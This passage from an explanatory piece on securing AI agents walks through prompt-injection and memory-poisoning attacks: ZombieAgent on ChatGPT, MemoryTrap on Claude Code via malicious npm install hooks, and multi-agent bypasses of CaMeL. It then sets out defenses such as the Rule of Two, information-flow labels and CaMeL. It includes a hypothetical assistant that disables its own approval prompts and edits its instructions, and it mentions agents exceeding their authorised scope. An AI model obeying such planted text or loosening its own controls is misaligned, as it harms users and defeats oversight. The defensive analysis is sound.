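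Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Its developer can remove A by admitting only mail from trusted senders, B by keeping the assistant away from real data, or C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or only drafts that a person has checked. Filtering senders wouldn't be enough for the bookkeeper because the thief writes from a real supplier's mailbox, and an assistant without real data couldn't do her work. Limiting recipients suits her better. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) points out that this restricts what a tool will accept instead of removing the tool.

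Willison later objected to a diagram in which Meta labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an assistant with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an assistant without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

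### Whether the rule survives memory

Suppose the firm follows the rule by splitting the bookkeeper's work. Monday's session receives only the supplier's email and can't open the ledger or send anything. Thursday's session can read client records and send mail, but receives no outside messages.

| Property | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes | No, unless the saved note counts |
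| B: sensitive systems or private data | No, unless the memory store counts | Yes |
| C: changing state or communicating | No, unless saving the note counts | Yes |

Neither session appears to have all three properties, but the attack works as before because the note connects them.

The problem is that a fresh context window isn't empty. A new session clears the conversation, but the runtime still loads the thief's note.

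The firm could correct for this by treating a note as untrustworthy if it came from a session that read untrustworthy text. Let Aₛ be true if session s reads such text directly. The corrected property A*ₛ is then

A*ₛ = Aₛ or A*ᵣ for some earlier session r whose notes s loads.

Thursday's session now has all three properties, so the assistant needs approval before it sends the invoices. The correction depends on recorded sources and passes from one note to the next, like the authority rule of Xu and colleagues. An assistant that loads its whole memory every time would therefore soon need supervision for every task that involves private data and outgoing mail.

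Alternatively, the firm could apply the rule when the assistant saves the note. Bhattarai and Vu use a version of the trifecta that counts writing to persistent memory as an external action, like sending mail or modifying a database. By this definition, Monday's session has property C. Meta's wording is unclear on whether writing to memory counts. mbgsec asked whether "change state" includes the assistant's internal state, guessed that it didn't, and considered the question crucial for assistants with a lasting scratch pad.

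Even under this definition, Monday's session has only two properties, A and C, which the Rule of Two allows. In practice, such a session usually has B as well, because an assistant that reads the bookkeeper's mail can see her private messages. In the strict split, the firm would also have to count the memory store as a sensitive system for the session to have all three properties. Ayzenberg's explanation supports doing so, since the store guides later sessions that have access to client records and therefore matters to the bookkeeper's security.

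With both additions, the rule catches the attack on Monday, but the assistant can no longer save anything from outside mail without approval. The bookkeeper would have to confirm each delivery date and change of opening hours. Otherwise the assistant would forget them, as it would under the quarantine that Jiang and colleagues tested.

Bhattarai and Vu accept that strict labels will sometimes block legitimate work, so they propose declassification, an explicit and logged step that lets information flow where its label would otherwise forbid it. They aim to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and keep the drop in task success below 10%, but these are targets, not results. They also propose refusing, by default, any write to memory shared between users or across all tasks, which would be less work for the bookkeeper than confirming every note. Both the delivery date and the thief's claim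 would then be limited to work on the paper supplier.

The same problem arises when an assistant's configuration changes during a session. Meta says an assistant may safely begin with A and C, then gain access to internal systems if the runtime permanently disables communication for that session. But if the assistant can save a note before the session ends, a later session with mail access can still carry out the attack.

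### Separating memory from connected accounts in ChatGPT

OpenAI used a restriction of this kind in ChatGPT, but the security firm Radware found a way around it, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*. ChatGPT can use "connectors" to reach outside accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from using its memory feature in any chat where it had already used a connector, which should have stopped an attacker from planting a memory through an email. OpenAI also prevented ChatGPT from opening web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

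Radware found that ChatGPT could still use the two features in the opposite order, reading its memory and then using a connector. A file that the user shared could also plant memories without any connector. In Radware's demonstration, such a file got ChatGPT to save two rules. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to open a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. It was also to remember any sensitive information the user shared.

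In later chats, ChatGPT read these rules, fetched the email through the connector and sent private data to the attacker before answering the user. The web addresses for sending the data were in the email, so the restriction on addresses in memory didn't block them.

The attack crossed all three boundaries. ChatGPT treated a file and an email as instructions, stored some of those instructions in memory, and used the user's permission to read her mailbox. The attack isn't a pure test of the Rule of Two, because the later chats read a malicious email and therefore had all three properties on their own. The stored rule made ChatGPT open that email every time, even when the user had asked about something else.

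Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware sells protection against such attacks, but Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, confirmed it could reproduce the attack. Radware's account describes a demonstration, not an attack by criminals.

### MemoryTrap

In MemoryTrap, an attack on the programming assistant Claude Code that researchers at Cisco disclosed in 2026, the attacker started with permissions and used them to reach memory and instructions. It worked as follows:

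1. The user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded software project. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed.
2. The package manager, npm, lets a package run code during installation. The hostile code therefore ran with the user's rights.
3. That code overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global settings so that a hook script would add text to the context window before every prompt.
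4. It changed the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code would always start with automatic memory switched on.
5. In later sessions, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into its system prompt.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security practices disguised as project requirements. When they asked where to store an access key, Claude Code gave no warning and recommended a source file that would become part of the project's shared history.

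This attacker had a much stronger position than someone who can only email the bookkeeper. He didn't need to persuade the model to save anything, because his code wrote the memory files directly. That code could presumably have stolen the user's files straight away, but poisoning the memory gave him lasting influence over advice the user would trust. Hooks normally serve as a safeguard, but anyone who can edit the settings can install one, and the attack used them against the user.

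Cisco found that the attack persisted across every project and session on the machine, even after a restart. Cisco also warned that the bad practices could spread to colleagues who use the same tools. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the researchers, described a poisoned memory passing to other users and to subagents, which are assistants that handle part of another assistant's task. Cisco's account doesn't demonstrate that wider spread.

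Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduced the danger because memory files no longer had the same authority over the model's core instructions. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Habler calls the change the right fix for the attack path his team found, but warns that hooks and local settings are also part of an assistant's trusted environment.

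Anthropic did not treat the ability to change those files as a flaw. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, deliberately lets programs running under that account change settings and memories, and holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. Personal computers ordinarily work this way, but this arrangement is less satisfactory when the assistant proposes the installation, because the user may take the proposal as a sign that the package is safe.

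### Assistants that change their own settings

If a user had suspected a false memory and switched off Claude Code's automatic memory, MemoryTrap's change to the command-line settings would have switched it back on at the next launch. A similar feedback loop can arise without malware if an assistant can edit the instructions, permissions or settings that control it.

Suppose the firm lets the bookkeeper's assistant edit its own settings to adapt to her habits. One of these settings requires her approval before the assistant emails a new address. After reading the thief's email on Monday, the assistant saves a note that she finds approval prompts for the archive tiresome. On Tuesday it reads the note and turns those prompts off, and on Thursday it sends the copies without asking. It then adds a line to its instruction file describing the copies as normal practice. If she deletes the note,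 the changed setting and the new instruction remain, and either could lead the assistant to write the note again.

If an assistant can freely edit the settings that determine what it may do without approval, the damage can go far beyond its original permissions. A single edit can add any action the settings can express. The firm therefore has to judge the assistant by everything it could permit itself to do. In a guide for businesses, OpenAI recommends that authorization and policy controls remain effective when assistants are mistaken or misaligned, and a control that the assistant can switch off doesn't meet that standard.

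The firm could still let the assistant reduce its own permissions, as long as a program outside the model enforces

Pₜ₊₁ ⊆ Pₜ

for every change that a person hasn't approved. No series of edits by the assistant could then add a permission. An attacker might get it to give up permissions it needs, but the administrator could restore them. The program would have to protect every file that affects the settings. In MemoryTrap, one of those files belonged to the command line, not to Claude Code.

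Written instructions need a stricter rule, because a program can't reliably determine whether a new sentence gives the assistant more freedom or less. The sentence "Treat the archive as part of the firm" doesn't mention permissions, but it could change how the model applies the manager's ban on writing to strangers. A person should therefore review every change to the instruction file, even if the assistant adapts more slowly as a result.

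Recovering from such an attack also takes the firm more work. Before cleaning the memory, the administrator has to restore the assistant's settings and instructions from a copy that the assistant could never edit. Otherwise the assistant may recreate the false note when it restarts.

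## Enforcing the rules outside the model

The administrator can trust the clean copy of the settings because the assistant cannot edit it, no matter what the model writes. The bookkeeper's mail, the ledger and the assistant's memory need the same kind of protection. Designers of shared computers worked out most of the principles for this protection half a century ago.

### Four principles from 1975

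Besides least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey sets out several other design principles, and four of them apply directly to the bookkeeper's assistant.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The program in front of the mail tool has to check the fortieth statement in a batch as well as the first, and mail from an overnight job as well as mail the bookkeeper requests. Pirch and colleagues describe a less obvious gap. A malicious skill that can change where the machine looks for programs can point a trusted tool's name to the attacker's program. The check would then approve a call to the mail tool, but the attacker's program would run instead. To prevent this, the runtime has to fix which program each name refers to and prevent skills from changing it.

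Under fail-safe defaults, the system grants access only where a rule permits it. For email, this means using a list of approved addresses rather than a list of known criminals' addresses, because a thief can register a new address in minutes. The principle also covers breakdowns, so if the checking program crashes, the system should hold the mail.

Separation of privilege means requiring two approvals for a sensitive action. The firm could require both the bookkeeper and the manager to approve any change to a supplier's bank account. A second model that reads the same email is a poor second check, since text that deceives one model may deceive the other. The manager's approval isn't much better if she approves whatever the bookkeeper has approved.

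Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple so people can inspect all of it. A program that checks an address against a list may need only a few dozen lines, but one that judges whether a message is appropriate would probably need its own language model, which nobody can inspect line by line.

### The assistant as an operating system

Operating systems apply these principles to untrusted programs and users. Pirch and colleagues match the parts of an assistant to the parts of an operating system as follows.

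| Part of the assistant | Counterpart | In the bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Proposes a change to a supplier's record |
| Runtime | Kernel, the core that controls access to the machine | Decides whether to run the editing tool |
| Tools | System calls, the requests a program can make to the kernel | The five tools |
| Skills | Programs | A recipe for reconciling accounts |
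| Context window | Working memory | The request, the email and the ledger entry |
| Files | Disk storage | The saved notes and the manager's page of instructions |
| Gateway | Network connection | Admits messages from the bookkeeper |
| Timers | Scheduler | Start the monthly statement job |

In this comparison, the model corresponds to a user of an operating system rather than to the kernel. An operating system should stay secure even when someone tricks a user into running malicious software, and the runtime should likewise enforce its rules even when someone has deceived the model.

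When a Unix user chains several programs together, each program has its own memory and receives only what the previous one passes on. But an assistant's tools share one context window, so the supplier's email is still there when the model decides what to write in the ledger. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four assistants they studied. They suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs.

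Sandboxing and network filtering are easier to transfer. A sandbox gives a program a limited view of the machine, such as one folder and no passwords. NemoClaw runs the whole assistant in a sandbox, while IronClaw sandboxes individual tools, except those it reaches through an MCP server. A network filter limits which outside addresses a program can contact. It wouldn't stop copies from going to the thief's archive address, because all the firm's mail leaves through the same mail server, and the filter detects only a permitted connection to that server. Only the program in front of the mail tool can read the recipient's address.

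### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on each of the four assistants. The attacker either chatted with the assistant or supplied a malicious skill. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three trials. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded what the assistant did, so they didn't have to rely on its replies. The table gives the number of successes out of the attacks that applied to each assistant.

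| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
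| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, mainly because those assistants lacked the features the attacks targeted. The totals are a poor way to rank the assistants by overall safety, because an attack that lists the other users counts as much as one that rewrites the assistant's own code.

Sandboxes made the clearest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use one by default, and all five attacks in that group succeeded against it, compared with 2 of 15 against the other three assistants. None succeeded against Nanobot, but that result depended on a sandbox that is off by default and that the researchers had switched on. Nanobot's small core, with a main loop of under 6,000 lines, didn't make up for the lack of separation between users, and the assistant still gave one user's data to another.

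That attack, in which one user told the assistant a secret and another got it by asking, was one of two that worked on all four assistants. In the other, the assistant sent messages without authorisation. A sandbox around the whole assistant stops neither attack, because the assistant needs its users' data and its messaging account for ordinary work.

These results are for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, while 6 of the 12 still worked on IronClaw. The choice of model therefore mattered a good deal for OpenClaw, but Pirch and colleagues limited how much they adapted the attacks to save money, and a persistent attacker might do better. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 retrieved the other user's secret but showed the attacker only a redacted version. No access control had stopped the request, so only the model's redaction protected the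 secret.

### Propose, decide, execute

In Trinity, an architecture that Bhattarai and Vu propose, the model has no direct access to sensitive tools. Each action takes three steps:

1. **Propose.** The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in the details, for example "edit the paper supplier's record, bank account, new value 9025".
2. **Decide.** A program that contains no language model computes a function σ, which returns "allow" or "deny". It considers the action, the details and the context, such as who is logged in and where the data came from.
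3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", another trusted program turns the proposal into a real tool call.

Let A be the list of possible actions, and let σ be the function that decides whether to deny an action. Theorem 4.1 covers systems in which σ is deterministic and correctly implemented, uses no language model, and checks every action. In such a system, no series of model outputs can cause an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

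The theorem follows almost directly from its conditions, so the hard part is building a system that meets them. For example, a skill that replaces the mail tool with its own program would break the condition that σ checks every action. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is good.

The trusted part of Trinity consists of a parser, the policy program, a label checker, the programs that call the tools, and a log. Bhattarai and Vu want it to be small enough to audit. They aim for a typical delay of under 50 milliseconds per decision, a small addition to the seconds a model often takes to respond.

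An attacker can still influence which permitted actions the model proposes, because Trinity's planning model reads untrusted text. The sample policy requires confirmation before the assistant opens confidential files only if the most recent input was untrusted. Suppose the assistant reads the thief's email and then the firm's price list. The policy no longer requires confirmation, because the price list is trusted, although the email is still in the context window. A reliable policy has to account for everything the model has read.

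### Separate labels for secrecy and integrity

Information-flow labels are a way to do this. A label is a tag on a piece of data that limits where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for secrecy and another for integrity, meaning how far the firm can trust the data. In one version, the secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and the integrity label lists the people who may have written it. For data that combines x and y,

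readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

Suppose the bookkeeper and the manager may read a ledger entry, and the bookkeeper and the paper supplier may read an email. Only the bookkeeper may read a summary of both. If the manager wrote the ledger entry and the supplier wrote the email, either could have influenced the summary.

A program can then apply two policies to each tool call. It allows an action with serious consequences only if everything that influenced the call is trusted, and it allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

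Bhattarai and Vu give a single ordering as their example:

untrusted ≤ internal ≤ confidential.

Data may move up this ordering but not down. This protects secrets, because a confidential statement can't go to a public chat, which is labeled "untrusted". But the thief's email is also untrusted, and the rule for saving memories requires only that the destination rank at least as high as the source, so the thief's note about the archive address can be saved to internal memory.

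Reversing the rule would keep the email out of internal memory, but would let confidential statements out to the public. The system therefore needs a second label. In *SPA*, data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s),

where C is the level of secrecy and I is the level of integrity. The thief's note passes the secrecy test, because the bookkeeper's memory is at least as private as her mail. It fails the integrity test if that memory accepts only trusted data.

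Trinity could still catch the note if the note kept its "untrusted" label in memory and a separate policy checked for that label before the assistant sent mail. That policy would use the label to measure integrity, which the ordering itself doesn't measure.

Using labels alone greatly restricts what an ordinary assistant can do. Once the supplier's email is in the context window, everything the model writes may be influenced by it, so it all has to count as untrusted. If sending mail is a serious action, the assistant couldn't even reply to the supplier without breaking the policy on serious actions.

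### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this by having a model write the whole plan before any untrusted text arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to find the invoice number in the paper supplier's latest email and send the supplier the matching payment notice. The plan is a short program, roughly like this:

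```
email   = read_mail("paper supplier", "latest")
number  = ask_reader("Which invoice is this about?", email)
notice  = search_files("payment notice", number)
address = read_ledger("paper supplier", "email address")
send_mail(address, notice)
```

CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the bookkeeper's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the program in a restricted form of the Python language.
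2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, without showing the contents to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, in this case an invoice number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and keeps track of which values it depends on.
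5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

If the thief's email asks for copies of all statements, it may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't add a line to the program. At worst, it can return a false invoice number, which might lead the program to fetch another supplier's payment notice and send it to the thief. A policy can block this because the notice's tag doesn't list the paper supplier as a permitted reader. CaMeL therefore needs the tags as well as the separation between the two models.

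### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give detailed figures for a modified version of AgentDojo. They divided the tools among two to four specialised assistants, with an orchestrator assistant assigning their work. Each assistant used CaMeL separately. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, based on 949 attacked tasks per model and setup.

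| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The researchers configured no security policies, so the improvement comes from the fixed plans alone. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that also involves several assistants, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

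For those two models, the table shows a gain of at most 1.5 points, which seems small next to the loss of 13.4 points of useful work. But AgentDojo's attacks are not adaptive, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't mean it would resist stronger attacks. The case for CaMeL on the newest models therefore depends more on adaptive attackers than on these figures.

### When one protected assistant instructs another

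CaMeL protects a single assistant, but the protection can fail when one assistant gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this by asking a system of three CaMeL assistants to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden request to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database assistant followed their plans correctly. But the orchestrator's plan put the summary into its instruction to the messaging assistant, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. The messaging assistant's privileged model then read the hidden request and added an email to its plan.

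Every attack that got past CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way. The fix resembles a parameterised query. The orchestrator sends a fixed instruction, such as "send the recipient the content provided", and passes the summary separately as a variable that the next planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. With this change, no attacks in the benchmark succeeded, and the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

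### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they may reject a plan only after part of it has run. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send 40 statements and the thirty-first has a forbidden recipient, 30 have already gone out. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their system converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path through them against rules such as "the mail tool never runs with an untrusted recipient". It can also check that a required step eventually happens, such as closing a ticket the assistant opened.

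If a path breaks a rule, the checker gives the privileged model an example of the failure and prompts it for a new plan. CaMeL's own policies are still needed because some facts, such as who may read a file, may be known only when the tool runs. The checker also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Labels that last between sessions

A saved note can bypass a fixed plan in much the same way as a message between assistants. If the runtime puts the thief's note into the privileged model's context window on Thursday, the note can influence that day's plan before any tool runs. *SPA*, a design from August 2026, keeps stored content away from the planner.

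Its example resembles the bookkeeper's case. On Monday a user asks the assistant to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner receives a description of the stored item, including its format and the request that produced it, but not the invoice or the account number. Its plan can refer to the item, which keeps the labels it had on Monday. A checker tracks those labels through the plan and rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted data.

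PerMIT also hides stored text from the planner but lets the user approve a value for a particular tool. *SPA* rejects a plan that fails its check and doesn't ask the planner for another. Repeated attempts, guided by the checker's objections, might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. Nikolaou's team accepts that risk to repair plans with accidental mistakes.

One standard attack succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% of the time on a version with several linked requests. But with the label checks on, *SPA* completed only 29.0% of the AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.0%, and 35.3% of those in the linked version, down from 62.5%. This was mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data in actions that require trusted data, such as copying a delivery date from a supplier's email into the ledger.

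### Who writes the policy

Someone has to decide what each of these systems should allow. In CaMeL, a policy is a piece of Python code, and *SPA* notes that the resulting guarantee depends on the policies for individual tools being correct and complete. The bookkeeper's manager probably can't write these policies. A vendor could supply defaults, but it doesn't know which suppliers may see which documents. A uniform flow rule reduces the work, but someone still has to choose the labels for every tool.

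A language model can translate a requirement from plain English into a formal rule, as Nikolaou and colleagues allow. Ordinary software can then reject a rule that refers to a tool that doesn't exist. But the software can't determine whether the rule expresses what the manager meant, so a person who understands both the requirement and the rule should compare them.

Bhattarai and Vu treat the difficulty of writing policies as the most serious objection to their design. They recommend strict policies with explicit, logged exceptions, and argue that training a model has the same problem and can only address it through pattern matching. This is a fair reply to someone who would rely on training instead, but it doesn't help a small firm that has nobody to maintain the exceptions.

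### Whether strict rules have to block so much

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would use it routinely. If protection makes an assistant fail at nearly half the work it used to do, a firm may well switch the protection off.

Costa and colleagues try to reduce the loss with FIDES, a system that hides a tool's result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. The planner can therefore read ordinary trusted data and adjust its next step, which isn't possible when the plan is fixed in advance. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using o1, though both models are now old.

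With policy checks turned off, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, so the hiding mechanism itself has a fairly small effect on task completion. But without those checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES. This differs from CaMeL's results without policies, probably because the FIDES planner can choose new actions after reading untrusted text.

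Another way to lose less work is to find out which inputs affected a model's answer. The system then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone and gives the new answer only their labels. If the supplier's email did not affect the answer to a question about the ledger, that answer could stay trusted.

### Harm through a permitted action

An attacker may be able to steal data using only permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible email. Secrecy labels can block that email if the data is labelled correctly. They are less effective when the action itself reveals something. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to send a reminder only to suppliers whose rivals have quoted a lower price. A supplier who receives the reminder learns that a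 rival is cheaper, although the message contains nothing from the ledger. Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this kind because preventing them would rule out most useful work with private data.

The model may also mistakenly choose a harmful action that it is permitted to take. In 2026, some agents exceeded their authorised scope without an outside attacker, which is another reason not to rely on the model's own restraint. *APPA* (2026) argues that content filters can't replace enforced limits on data flow when an agent errs without being attacked. Integrity labels help little here, because a mistaken plan based on the bookkeeper's own request counts as trusted. Secrecy labels and lists of approved recipients still work, since they don't depend on why the assistant made the call.

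### Decisions that depend on untrusted text

Some tasks have no single plan that works for every possible email. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent as long as the planner can refer to them without reading them, but "Do what this email asks" is not, because the right actions depend on what the email says.

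CaMeL can handle some of these tasks by putting alternatives in the plan. For example, the assistant might pay an invoice if the supplier's email confirms delivery and hold the payment otherwise. Whoever writes the email can't add a third option but can choose between these two. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the plan, though a false confirmation may still lead the firm to pay for paper that never arrived.

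*SPA* treats every action inside such a branch as depending on the email. If the payment tool requires trusted data, the checker rejects the plan, even when the account number comes from the firm's own records. This prevents the assistant from acting on a false confirmation, but also from acting on a true one.

As a compromise, FIDES lets a quarantined model reduce the email to a yes-or-no answer, which a policy can accept in a serious action because it carries only one bit of information. Someone still has to decide which questions are safe. A false "yes" to "Has the paper arrived?" could lead the firm to pay for a delivery it never received. Several answers together also carry more information, and eight are enough to identify any one of the firm's 200 suppliers.

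A new bank account number can't be reduced to a yes-or-no answer. If the bookkeeper typed it in herself, the system would label it as trusted, even if she had copied it from the email without calling the supplier to confirm it.
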